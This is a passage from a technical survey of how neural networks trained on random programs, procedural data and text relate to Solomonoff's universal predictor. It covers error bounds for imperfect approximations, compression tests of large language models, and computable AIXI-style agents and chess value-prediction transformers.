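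All the networks had a lower average loss than this bound. They predicted each sequence without seeing the program that the bound uses, so they had clearly learned many of the patterns that random programs produce. But the result does not show that they came close to M, whose loss is lower than the bound by an unknown amount. For example, a program can have any number of left or right moves and unmatched closing brackets before `+[.]` and still print only 1s. These variants alone raise the total weight by a factor of 1.75 and lower M's loss by 0.8 bits.

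The test sequences also came from the same generator as the training data. The output of `+[.]` would have appeared around 27,000 times among a network's 64 million training sequences. A network can therefore perform well on average largely by predicting common, simple outputs. Regret was higher for sequences from longer programs, as expected of an approximation to M, but this may also be because longer programs are rarer in the training data.

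### Longer sequences

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. The transformers, including the large one that had matched the optimum at 256 symbols, failed on the longer Markov sequences. The LSTMs got worse only gradually, and context tree weighting works at any length.

Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is how the transformers represented positions. Each position had a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values, so positions 257 to 1,024 produced inputs that were absent from training. An LSTM has no such input and applies the same update at every step. The experiment did not isolate this cause. Doing so would require training transformers that differ only in their position encodings.

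Whatever the cause, the failure shows that a network can match a Bayesian mixture at the training length but not on longer sequences, whereas Solomonoff's guarantee covers sequences of any length.

### Transfer to the other tasks

An approximation to M should also predict sequences from sources that were not in its training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks trained on random programs on the Chomsky tasks and the Markov sources. On the Chomsky tasks, the transformers benefited most, but the researchers report only a "small increase in accuracy". The LSTMs did best on the Markov sources, after both architectures were retrained on random programs with a two-symbol alphabet.

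The baseline for the Markov sources, a predictor that gives both symbols a probability of one half, is easy to beat. Half of the sources in the experiment consisted of a single coin, so counting 0s and 1s is nearly optimal for them. Over 256 flips of such a coin, the baseline has an average regret of about 113 bits, compared with about 4 for a predictor that counts. The transfer results therefore show that networks learn something reusable from training on random programs, but this could be as simple as tracking frequencies and repetitions.

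### Random computation as preparation for real data

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Peter Bloem later tested whether such training helps with real data. He replaced the random programs with LSTMs whose weights were random. Each LSTM reads sequences from a pool and writes new ones that go back into the pool, so later sequences result from more computation. Bloem trained transformers of several sizes on about 20 million sequences of 512 characters and then tested them on unfamiliar data without further training. He compared them with a Markov model that was given the same context and predicted each character from at most the five before it.

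The transformers clearly beat the Markov model on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, and larger ones did better. On most of the artificial test data, they did worse than the Markov model. In one artificial task, each block of six random bits is followed by the same bits in reverse order. A perfect predictor needs 0.5 bits per character, but the transformers did not solve the task. M would learn the rule after a limited number of errors, because a short program can generate such sequences from random bits. Bloem therefore concedes that "universal" is a slight overstatement for the method as tested.

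Bloem then trained one of the transformers further on Wikipedia or Linux source code. It improved faster than an identical network that started from random weights and was about a million sequences ahead, but both ended up at a similar level. This comparison doesn't count the 20 million synthetic sequences used in the earlier training, so the method saves computation only if the trained network is reused for many later tasks. Bloem also tried the random programs of Grau-Moya and colleagues as training data, with higher limits on time and memory, but the random LSTMs worked better. Possible reasons are that graphics processors can run LSTMs much faster, which allows more computation per sequence, and that LSTM outputs may have more in common with natural language.

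Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, tested a similar idea on language models with up to 3 billion parameters. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state according to the same local rule. Their grids had 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states, and each sequence of grids followed a new rule, defined by a small random neural network. A model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. The models trained on 164 million tokens of this data before training on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

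Training on automata before 98 billion tokens of web text lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's perplexity by about 6%. Perplexity is 2 raised to the log-loss in bits, so this saves about 0.09 bits per token. The model also needed 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach the final perplexity of a model trained on text alone. The automata made up less than 0.2% of its training data. In a separate comparison, preliminary training on automata helped more than preliminary training on ten times as many tokens of natural text. Lee and colleagues suggest that models first learn shallow patterns from text, whereas predicting each automaton requires working out its hidden rule.

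The effect on reasoning tests was less consistent. With 32 attempts per problem, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of varied tasks, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts. Performance on the programming test HumanEval did not improve significantly.

The automata do not seem to help by approximating a universal prior, because the best choice of automata depended on the later data. Web text benefited most from automata whose output was hard to compress, while code, which is more compressible than web text, benefited most from simpler ones. Most of the gain came from the attention layers, which let a transformer look up relevant earlier symbols. After training on automata, the models had 22 times as many components that search for earlier matches to the current pattern as randomly initialized models. In the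 other layers, keeping the weights learned from automata made predictions of web text worse. The models appear to have learned general ways of using context, along with habits that suited only automata.

Other studies have found benefits from simple artificial data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports gains on language, code and informal mathematics that persist after fine-tuning. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different tasks create useful structure in different parts of the network. The pretraining data need not resemble the data the model is later used on. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites work in which training on sequences from formal languages improved image models and training on music improved language models.

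### Do large language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor?

Large language models also train on log-loss, but their data are mostly text from people instead of the outputs of random programs. Because many different processes produce this text, the argument about meta-training suggests that a language model should learn a broad mixture over them. Genewein and colleagues describe such a model as a Bayesian predictor for a "highly biased but approximately universal distribution". They consider these models among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far, but think the remaining gap is large. A model has a limited context, and human text does not cover the outputs of all programs.

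*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the stronger claim that training provably approximates M and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. Hector Zenil and colleagues examine this argument in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A trained model can serve as part of a program that prints a text from its compressed form. Such programs contribute to M, so they give a lower bound on it, and better predictions raise the bound. But the bound is close to M only if all other programs contribute little, and a later version of the argument assumes that they do. Any computable predictor gives a lower bound in the same way, even one that assigns all symbols equal probability, so the construction does not show that language models are especially close to M.

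#### Evidence from compression

The best evidence for the claim is how well the models compress data they did not train on. Genewein and colleagues report results from Delétang and colleagues, who used models trained on text to compress images and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the model's size.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
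|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The largest model beat the specialized formats on both images and speech, so it must have picked up the patterns in that data from the context. But all the compressors worked on separate 2,048-byte pieces to match the models' context, and conventional compressors may do better on whole files. If the model's size is counted, the largest model is useless for compressing this one gigabyte of data, with an adjusted compression rate of about 14,000%.

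The small transformer more than doubled the size of the images, using about 17 bits per byte when a predictor that considers all bytes equally likely needs 8. M cannot fail this way because dominance limits its total extra loss compared with such a simple predictor, whereas the small transformer's extra loss grew by about 9 bits with every byte on average.

Training small models on several kinds of data does not remove this weakness. *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (2025) describes transformers trained on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, or a combination of these. Some with no more than 20 million parameters beat standard compressors even when the compressed size included the model. But according to Genewein and colleagues, they did so only on the kinds of data they had trained on. A model trained on text and images, for example, compressed new images well but not audio.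 Transfer to new kinds of data must therefore appear somewhere between 20 million and about a billion parameters, unless it comes from the big models' larger and more varied training texts.

#### Comparisons with exact mixtures

Other tests examine the models' probabilities. For instance, if a Bayesian predictor of coin flips gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads, its forecasts for the flip after that must also average 60% over the two possible results of the next flip. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Falck and colleagues that found systematic violations of this consistency condition in large language models. They attribute the violations to the amortization gap between a trained network and the exact mixture.

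Zenil and colleagues compared 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, to a mixture over a small class of programs. The class contains 177,591 rules for generating sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The mixture gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions, and gives 10% of its weight to a predictor that only counts how often each digit has appeared. Encoding a sequence with the mixture therefore takes at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits more than encoding it with the counting predictor.

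Every language model exceeded this limit within 24 digits on its worst sequence. The best model needed 4.5 bits more than the counting predictor, the median model 36.5 more and the worst 128 more. The worst model therefore used at least 128 bits on a sequence that uniform guessing encodes in 38. Zenil and colleagues followed six models for 256 digits. Three levelled off at about 7 to 13 extra bits, while the excess kept growing for the other three.

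However, the 3.3-bit limit depends on the weight of 10%, and M might exceed it too. M's limit is the length of the shortest program for the counting predictor, which is probably much more than 3.3 bits on most machines. In BrainPhoque, a single instruction takes 2.8 bits. The three models whose extra loss kept growing are better evidence against the claim, because M's extra loss would eventually level off. But 256 digits are too few to show that theirs never would. The measurements also ignored any probability that a model gave to symbols other than the three digits, and for one model this was up to 83% of the total.

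Zenil and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions could come from any mixture of the 177,591 rules, whatever the weights. In 80 of 91 cases they could not, but M would fail this test too, because it gives some probability to sequences that none of the rules produce. The researchers found no reliable effect of model size. In one family of models, larger models seemed to give the rules weights closer to the mixture's, while another family showed the opposite trend. Much of the first trend disappeared when the digits had spaces between them.

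Zenil and colleagues also trained a neural network directly on sequences from this class. It fell 112 bits behind the counting predictor and was still losing about 5 bits per digit. An exact mixture over the class gives zero probability to any sequence outside the class, so it would not have been safe either unless it also included the counting predictor.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) used a machine that can run any program if it has enough memory. Its language has only five instructions, so they could run all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and calculate the exact Bayesian prediction for any set of examples. They tested 105 configurations of language models, from 0.8 billion parameters to frontier systems. In some tasks, a model saw a hidden program's outputs for a few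 inputs and had to predict its output for a new one. In others, it had to continue an output one symbol at a time.

The best models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly, but their probabilities did not match the Bayesian ones. Ozelim and Zenil could read the probabilities of 46 configurations. In 45 of these, the probabilities were further from the exact ones than those of a predictor that chooses among 0, 1 and "end" at random. Larger models were more accurate, but their probabilities were no closer to the exact ones.

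This shows that the models do not share the prior of this particular machine. They were told that one fixed program had produced the examples, but were given no description of the machine or of how much weight each program had. A model that updated perfectly by Bayes' rule from a different prior would therefore also have scored badly. The outputs were also short, and the choice of reference machine matters most for short sequences. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that the gap does not show that the models are irrational.

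Both studies measure the probabilities that a model assigns to the next symbol. A system that writes and tests programs before it answers may do much better, and Zenil and colleagues exclude such systems from their negative conclusion. They include the latest frontier systems, such as Fable and Astra, in this group.

#### What would test the claim

The evidence supports the claim that large language models have learned a broad mixture of patterns that extends to some kinds of data they never trained on, but not the stronger claim that they weight explanations by program length, as M does. The stronger claim is also hard to test unless it specifies a reference machine and an allowed error. A language model gives every string a positive probability, so for strings up to any given length, its probabilities are at least some fixed fraction of M's. The approximation would be excellent if that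 fraction were 2^(−10), but almost worthless if it were 2^(−10,000).

Ozelim and Zenil consider describing the machine and its prior in the prompt a necessary control. If the models' probabilities then moved close to the exact ones, the problem would be their default prior and not their ability to update it. Zenil and colleagues propose comparing sequences that an ordinary compressor shrinks equally well but that come from programs of different lengths. A predictor that resembles M should predict the sequences from shorter programs more accurately, while one that relies on surface statistics should not. Tests on much longer sequences could show whether a model's extra loss compared with simple predictors eventually stops growing.

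Researchers could also train a network on random programs for the five-instruction machine. They would then know both the distribution the network should learn and the exact Bayesian prediction after each history, so they could measure its error directly instead of using a loose upper bound.

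## How training error changes the prediction guarantee

A trained network never quite matches the mixture it imitates, so Solomonoff's guarantee does not automatically apply to it. Li and Teng studied networks whose expected log-loss is within η bits of the best possible. They found that such a network predicts almost as well as the exact mixture on average over all sources, but can do far worse on a source that rarely appears in training.

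Here ξ is the mixture of all the training sources, w is the weight of a source μ in that mixture, and π is the network's predictor. η is the total KL divergence from ξ to π over the whole sequence. A value of 0.01 is realistic for simple sources, since the networks trained on coins with changing biases came within hundredths of a bit of the exact predictor over 256 flips. Err(μ, π) is the total expected squared error of π's probabilities on data from μ, the quantity that Solomonoff's theorem bounds.

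### The bound for a single source

Li and Teng's Theorem 1 applies to every source in the mixture:

Err(μ, π) ≤ 1.1 · ( log₂(1/w) + η/w )

The first term is the exact mixture's bound, up to a constant factor, and the second comes from the training error. For w = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, the first term is 20 and the second is 0.01 × 1,048,576, or about 10,500.

η is divided by w because only a fraction w of the training sequences come from μ. If w is about one in a million, an excess loss of 10,000 bits on those sequences adds about 0.01 bits to the average. The proof uses a hypothetical tag on each sequence that indicates whether it came from μ. Among the sequences tagged as coming from μ, the divergence can be at most η/w. The tag is not part of the network's input, and accounting for this adds a term of order log₂(1/w).

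For the universal mixture, w is about 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of μ, so the bound becomes

Err(μ, π) = O( K + η · 2^K )

Each extra bit of complexity adds 1 to the first term and doubles the second. With η = 0.01, the second term overtakes the first at about K = 10. For a source with K = 100, the second term stays below the first only if η is less than about 8 × 10^(−29).

### Spoiling the predictions after a rare prefix

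The second term is not an artefact of the proof. Li and Teng construct predictors that really do make errors of this size.

Suppose a source always produces the same sequence, and ξ gives a small probability q to an opening segment y of that sequence. Suppose also that a predictor matches the exact mixture everywhere except in its next N predictions after y along the sequence, which are replaced with fair coin flips.

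Each replacement adds at most one bit of KL divergence when the altered history occurs, which has probability at most q under ξ. The total KL divergence is therefore at most qN. But the source always produces y, and at each altered step the predictor gives the correct next symbol a probability of only 1/2, so the squared error is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. With q = 2^(−20) and η = 0.01, N can be as large as 10,485 while qN stays below η, and these altered predictions add about 5,243 to the total error.

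The lower bound matches the upper bound only if the prefix is about as rare as the source. Li and Teng find infinitely many such sources for the universal mixture. Each outputs m ones, a zero, a string of m bits with no short description, and then zeros forever. Any program for the sequence has to encode that string, so ξ gives the prefix little more probability than the source's weight. The initial ones encode the string's length. Without them, a program would have to specify the length separately, which would weaken the lower bound by a polynomial factor in K.

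An ordinary test would probably miss such a fault. If sequences have 256 symbols, spoiling every prediction after the prefix y adds less than 0.00025 bits to the average log-loss. A test on 6,000 random sequences, as many as Grau-Moya and colleagues used for their Markov sources, would have about a 0.6% chance of including y. At this length the upper bound is also useless for w = 2^(−20), because the squared error cannot exceed 2 per symbol, or 512 in total.

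### The average over all sources

If the sources are instead weighted as they were in training, Li and Teng's Theorem 4 limits the average excess error of π over the exact mixture to η ln 2, which is about 0.007 for η = 0.01.

This follows from an exact identity. For sequences of any length,

average of Err(μ, π) = average of Err(μ, ξ) + Err(ξ, π)

where the averages use the training weights and Err(ξ, π) measures the squared difference between the network and the mixture on data from the mixture. The reason is the usual decomposition of squared distances into a variance and a squared distance from the mean. On the three-program machine from the earlier example, the exact probability of a 0 after 00 is 2/3, and this prediction has an average squared error of 0.2222. A network that predicts 0.6 has an average error of 0.2267. The difference is 0.0044, which is the square of the distance between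 0.6 and 2/3.

Both theorems hold for the rare-prefix predictor. Its extra error of 5,243 occurs on a source with weight 2^(−20), so it adds 0.005 to the average, less than the permitted 0.007. For each of infinitely many rare sources, some predictor with a small η fails this badly on it, but no such predictor can fail this badly on sources that make up much of the training data. Averaging the worst-case bounds would not show this, because the average of 1/w over infinitely many sources is infinite.

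The average-case result also holds for log-loss, where the average excess is exactly η. Genewein and colleagues write the expected log-loss on data from one source as the source's entropy plus the ideal predictor's excess loss plus the KL divergence from the ideal predictor to the network. This sum is correct on average over the training weights, but not necessarily for each source. If the exact mixture is nearly certain of the symbols after the rare prefix, the network's extra loss on that source is close to 10,485 bits, although the KL divergence is only 0.01.

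Squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, has no average-case result of this kind. Li and Teng give a counterexample with two sources. One prints only 1s and has weight 3/4, and the other prints only 0s and has weight 1/4. The mixture assigns probability 3/4 to the first symbol being 1, but assigning 9/10 would give the lowest average Hellinger error.

Li and Teng suggest that the contrast between the two theorems may help explain why language models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but still fail on unusual tasks. They compare it to distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Earlier studies found that distillation can improve average performance while making it worse for underrepresented groups.

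### Testing on a different mix of sources

Theorem 5 connects the two cases. Suppose the test uses new weights w′, and no source's new weight is more than C times its training weight. Compared with the exact mixture for the new weights, the network's average excess error is then at most

ln 2 · ( √(log₂ C) + √(Cη) )²

The first square root covers the mismatch between the two mixtures, and the second covers the training error, which can count up to C times as much as before. For η = 0.01, the bound is:

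| Largest increase in weight, C | Bound on the average excess error |
|---|---|
| 1 (same weights as in training) | 0.007 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 2^20, about a million | 7,900 |

The last row corresponds to testing only on the source with weight 2^(−20), which gives the worst case. If a source never appears in training, no finite C exists and the theorem gives no guarantee.

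The theorem gives a reason to add training data for important but rare tasks. If a fraction λ of the training sequences comes from one family of such tasks, C is at most 1/λ for that family, however rare it was before. Raising the share of the rare source from 2^(−20) to 1% lowers its bound from 7,900 to 8.9, provided training still achieves η = 0.01 on the new mix.

Li and Teng regard their own theorem as support for Grau-Moya and colleagues' proposal to combine the outputs of random programs with real data. The theorem supports adding real data to program outputs more strongly than adding program outputs to real data. Real data directly raises the weight of the tasks that matter, whereas program outputs do so only if random programs often produce similar sequences.

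The same calculation applies to fine-tuning, where replaying some of the original data can prevent a network from forgetting what it learned. If 90% of the fine-tuning sequences come from the new tasks and 10% from the original data, the bounds are about 0.17 on the new tasks and 3.2 on the original ones. Without replay, the theorem gives no bound for original tasks that are absent from the new data.

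#### Changing the reference machine

Using a different universal machine also changes the weights. If every source's complexity differs by at most c bits between the two machines, C is at most 4^c. The difference in complexity contributes a factor of up to 2^c, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 contributes another.

For the exact mixture, changing machines adds at most about 2c bits. For an approximation, the term Cη can be as large as 4^c · η. If the machines differ by only ten bits, which is less than four BrainPhoque instructions, C can already be about a million. The average-case guarantee therefore still holds after a change of machine, but its constant may be too large to be useful.

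In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) questions whether it means anything to say that a network approximates Solomonoff's predictor. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and limits on computation so that the predictor counts as an approximation. Sterkenburg concludes that it would be more useful to study which assumptions a learning method makes and which data they suit.

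### Training objectives that protect rare sources

Li and Teng describe two ways to make the worst case less severe without changing the data. One applies when the training sequences come with category labels. Training can then minimize the largest excess loss in any category instead of the average, so an excess of η bits within a category adds at most η ln 2 to the average squared error there, however rare the category is. The network does not need the labels to make predictions. But this method does not protect a rare source within a large category.

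The other method raises each sequence's log-loss to a power p of at least 2 before averaging, so that a few large losses count for more. The approximation term shrinks from η/w to (η/w)^(1/p). With p = 2 and the same numbers, it falls from about 10,500 to 102, although η now measures the excess in squared bits, so the two values of η are not directly comparable. The best predictor under this objective gives rare sequences more probability than the Bayesian mixture does, which adds a term to the guarantee that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

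### Finite training data

So far η has been the KL divergence from the true mixture, but a network learns from a finite sample of sequences. Li and Teng prove that the probability of this divergence exceeding the representation and optimization errors by any fixed amount falls exponentially as the sample grows. The expected divergence can still be infinite.

In their example, a learner sees m tosses of a fair coin and chooses whichever of two predictors fits them better. One predictor is certain of tails, and the other gives heads a probability of 1/4. If all m tosses come up tails, the learner chooses the first predictor, which gives heads zero probability and so has infinite KL divergence from the fair coin. The chance of 100 tails in 100 tosses is only about 8 × 10^(−31), but any positive chance of an infinite divergence makes the average divergence infinite.

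Squared error avoids the problem because it cannot exceed 2 per prediction. In the example, the predictor that is certain of tails has a squared error of 1/2, so it contributes negligibly to the average. Li and Teng therefore replace the KL condition with a limit on Err(ξ, π) and show that their theorems still hold with different constants. The average of Err(ξ, π) over possible training sets is at most the sum of the representation and optimization errors, plus a term that falls exponentially with the number of training sequences.

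The rate of this decrease depends on the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. If every binary sequence of 256 symbols is possible, the rarest has a probability of at most 2^(−256), and the proof gives no useful bound until there are more than 10^150 training sequences. Grau-Moya and colleagues used 64 million. The result shows that the effect of finite data eventually disappears, but not why realistic amounts of data are enough.

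Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, obtained a much more practical rate for a simpler problem. Their network receives noisy values of an unknown function at random points and predicts its value at a new point. As in Li and Teng's identity, the average error is the ideal predictor's error plus the network's distance from the ideal predictor. With m features in the network and N training prompts of p examples each, the part of this distance due to finite data is of order m/(pN) + 1/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features and a million prompts of 100 examples, this is about 10^(−5). Another term depends on how well m features can represent the ideal predictor, and it shrinks as m grows.

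The proof assumes that training finds the best parameters for the sample and that the order of the examples does not matter. The network in the proof gives every example equal attention. Program outputs do not fit these assumptions because their order carries most of the information.

### Sequences longer than those in training

Li and Teng's finite-data results apply only to test sequences of the same length as the training sequences, and they leave longer ones as an open problem. A loss measured over 256 symbols does not constrain a network's predictions at symbol 257. The transformers that matched the exact mixture at 256 symbols failed at 1,024.

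If ξ is the universal mixture, no fixed, computable network can keep η finite on sequences of unlimited length. Sterkenburg presents a version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in which some program, like the contrarian policy from the discussion of self-models, always prints a symbol to which the network gives a probability of at most 1/2. The network's squared error on this sequence is at least 1/2 at every step, so its total error is infinite. If η were finite, Li and Teng's bound would make the total error finite for every computable source, so η must grow without limit as the sequences get longer.

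This growth may be too slow to matter in practice. The contrarian program has to contain the network's parameters or the means to reproduce them, so it is long and has an extremely small weight.

Several results address longer inputs directly, though not for universal mixtures:

- Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates of how long training sequences must be. In the cases they studied, a transformer generalizes when its shorter training sequences can reproduce its internal behaviour on longer ones.
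- Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for transformers in general. An algorithm exists for transformers with fixed numerical precision, but the required length can be exponentially large.
- *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) compares longer training sequences with more numerous ones. For fixed-precision transformers and the same total number of symbols, longer sequences can be exponentially more efficient.

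Li and Teng suggest that a network could keep learning as it reads a long sequence, guided by the minimum description length principle. This principle selects the model that minimizes the combined length of the model's description and the data encoded with it. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) studies approximately optimal selection. If the chosen model's score is always within a fixed number of bits of the best, the total squared error remains finite. But the bound is of order 1/w even for exact selection, and the paper shows that errors of this order can occur. For w = 2^(−20), 1/w is about a million, so the method would not remove the problem with rare sources.

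If the score only has to be within a fixed percentage of the best, the total error can be infinite. For data that need one bit per symbol, a 1% tolerance allows 100 extra bits after 10,000 symbols, and this allowance keeps growing, so a wrong model may remain acceptable forever. Similarly, if a network has a constant excess loss per symbol, however small, η grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

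### Which predictor training finds

Li and Teng's worst-case theorems cover every predictor with a given η, including ones that no training method would produce. The sources in their lower bound end in an unbroken run of zeros. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* points out that a very simple predictor can learn all such sequences, however complex their beginnings. The rare-prefix predictor fails only because it stops following an obvious pattern after one particular string. A network uses the same parameters for all contexts, so one that has learned to continue runs of zeros will probably also do so after an unfamiliar beginning.

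Experiments on small problems give some idea of the predictors that gradient descent finds instead. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on sequences from K different Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. During training, the loss levelled off several times, near the losses of recognizable strategies. Some count how often each state occurs, or how often one state follows another. Others use such counts to infer which of the K training chains produced the sequence, and apply that chain's probabilities.

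A network that only counts single states makes errors on most chains, so its error is spread out rather than concentrated in one rare source. A network that identifies which training chain it is seeing is closer to the worst case, because it predicts well on familiar chains and can fail on new ones. The equivalent for random programs would be a network that recognizes common programs and predicts badly on those that were rare or absent in its training sample.

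*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) examines why a network learns one of these strategies rather than the other. It treats both as Bayesian predictors with different priors, one covering only the tasks seen in training and the other covering the whole distribution those tasks were drawn from. η alone does not show which of the two a network has learned.

A bound for a particular learning method could be much better than the worst case. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives one for Bayesian learning over a network's parameters, and it also applies to data from outside the training distribution. Applying it to an ordinary trained network would require showing that gradient descent behaves enough like Bayesian learning.

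## Working agents built from these designs

The agents with optimality proofs are incomputable, so researchers have tested versions that replace each ideal mixture with a practical predictor. The smallest use context tree weighting, and the larger ones use neural networks.

### Self-modelling inside a tree search

Catt and colleagues built their test agent on MC-AIXI-CTW, a computable approximation of AIXI that Joel Veness, Marcus Hutter and others published in 2011. MC-AIXI-CTW learns its environment with context tree weighting and chooses actions with Monte Carlo tree search. As in AlphaZero's search, each simulation starts in a tree of actions that earlier simulations tried. Once it leaves the tree, it continues with random actions. The search then uses the simulation's total reward to update the average rewards stored in the tree.

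The new agent, MC-Self-AIXI, uses a second context-tree model to learn from its own past actions. Its simulations draw their remaining actions from this self-model instead of choosing them at random.

Each agent ran once on each of five small tasks, for 10,000 steps and with 500 simulations per action. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

| Task | MC-AIXI (random actions) | MC-Self-AIXI (self-model) |
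|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Self-modelling clearly helped in three tasks, but Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two, which were easier. They ran each task only once, so readers can't tell how much the scores vary by chance.

The Tiger task suggests why a self-model helps. The agent can listen for a tiger, which gives a reward of −1, or open one of two doors, which gives 10 for the treasure and −100 for the tiger. An agent that picks among these three actions at random loses about 30 points per step on average. In simulations, these losses can hide the difference between a good and a bad first action. A self-model that has learned to listen before opening a door rarely simulates such mistakes.

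MC-AIXI can also reach optimal performance in these tasks with more data and computation, so the experiment mainly compares how fast the agents learn. Both agents ran the same number of simulations, but drawing an action from a context tree takes longer than drawing one at random, and the comparison does not account for the extra time.

MC-Self-AIXI also still uses search, so the experiment tests self-modelling as an aid to planning, a role much like that of the network that guides AlphaZero's search. A direct test of Self-AIXI would maximize over the first action only and use the self-model to predict all later ones.

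### AIQI with context trees

Kim and Lee tested AIQI-CTW, a version of AIQI that uses context trees to predict returns. Each of its N rotating predictors has its own tree model. The models read the whole history as bits but update their weights only on the bits that encode returns. Because there are few possible returns, the program can compute every probability exactly and needs no simulations.

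Kim and Lee compared AIQI-CTW with a baseline, MC-AIXI-CTW, on Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 Grid, using eight random seeds per experiment. AIQI-CTW predicted returns over 4, 2 and 12 steps respectively and ran for 100,000 steps in each task. The baseline ran for only 10,000 steps, with 200 simulations per action in the first two tasks and 40 in the grid, to keep its running time manageable.

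The results are reward curves, without a table of scores. In all three tasks AIQI-CTW did better for a given amount of computing time, since it decides much faster than an agent that searches. But this comparison favours an agent that can act many times with little computation. Where each step is expensive, as with a physical robot, reward per step would matter more.

The baseline's settings also make the curves hard to interpret. In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, its exploration rate starts at 0.999 and shrinks by a factor of 0.99999 per step, so it is still about 0.95 at the end of the 5,000-step learning period. In the other two tasks it is still about 0.6. The baseline's reward during this period therefore shows little of what it has learned. AIQI-CTW's runs are longer, and its exploration rate shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 per step in all three tasks, so it reaches its minimum of 0.01 after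 about 46,000 steps.

### Predicting action values in chess

The largest test of choosing actions by predicted value comes from chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a search-based chess engine. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the probability of winning, which would take a single machine about 8,864 days to compute.

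The transformer takes a position and a move as input and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of the chance of winning. The program computes the expected value of every legal move and plays the move with the highest. AIQI chooses actions in the same way, using a predicted distribution over a limited number of possible returns. The table compares the transformers with other programs.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
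|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

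The largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization cannot explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. But the transformer was 412 Elo points below the engine it imitated, and would score about 9% against it by the usual Elo formula.

Later work improved the method but did not close this gap. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same set-up and found that spreading each training label over neighbouring value ranges raised puzzle accuracy to that of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues adopted this technique for the results above. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, matched the earlier transformers with one-thirtieth of the computation by representing the positions of the pieces better.

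The chess program is trained on Stockfish's estimates, which assume strong play for the rest of the game, whereas AIQI predicts the return of its own policy. This difference caused a problem in won positions. The training labels gave every forced checkmate that Stockfish found a 100% chance of winning, regardless of how many moves it would take, so the network was trained to give a mate in three and a mate in five the same value. The program could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and it sometimes drew or lost. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the best moves in such positions, so the program's ratings against humans and bots do not come entirely from the network.

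Returns from the program's own games would have recorded these failures. Discounting would also help. With γ = 0.99 per move, a mate in three would be worth about 0.970 and a mate in five about 0.951, so they would fall in different value ranges.

### One network for the agent and its world

A network that predicts a whole sequence of actions and observations can serve as both a self-model and a world model. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes policies and world models as different ways of querying one joint distribution. The embedded agents' joint mixture ρ has the same structure.

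The survey *World Models* (2026) describes two early examples. Trajectory Transformer models sequences of states, actions and rewards, and plans by extending the most promising sequences. Gato is a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on data from more than 600 tasks, including games, robotics and dialogue.

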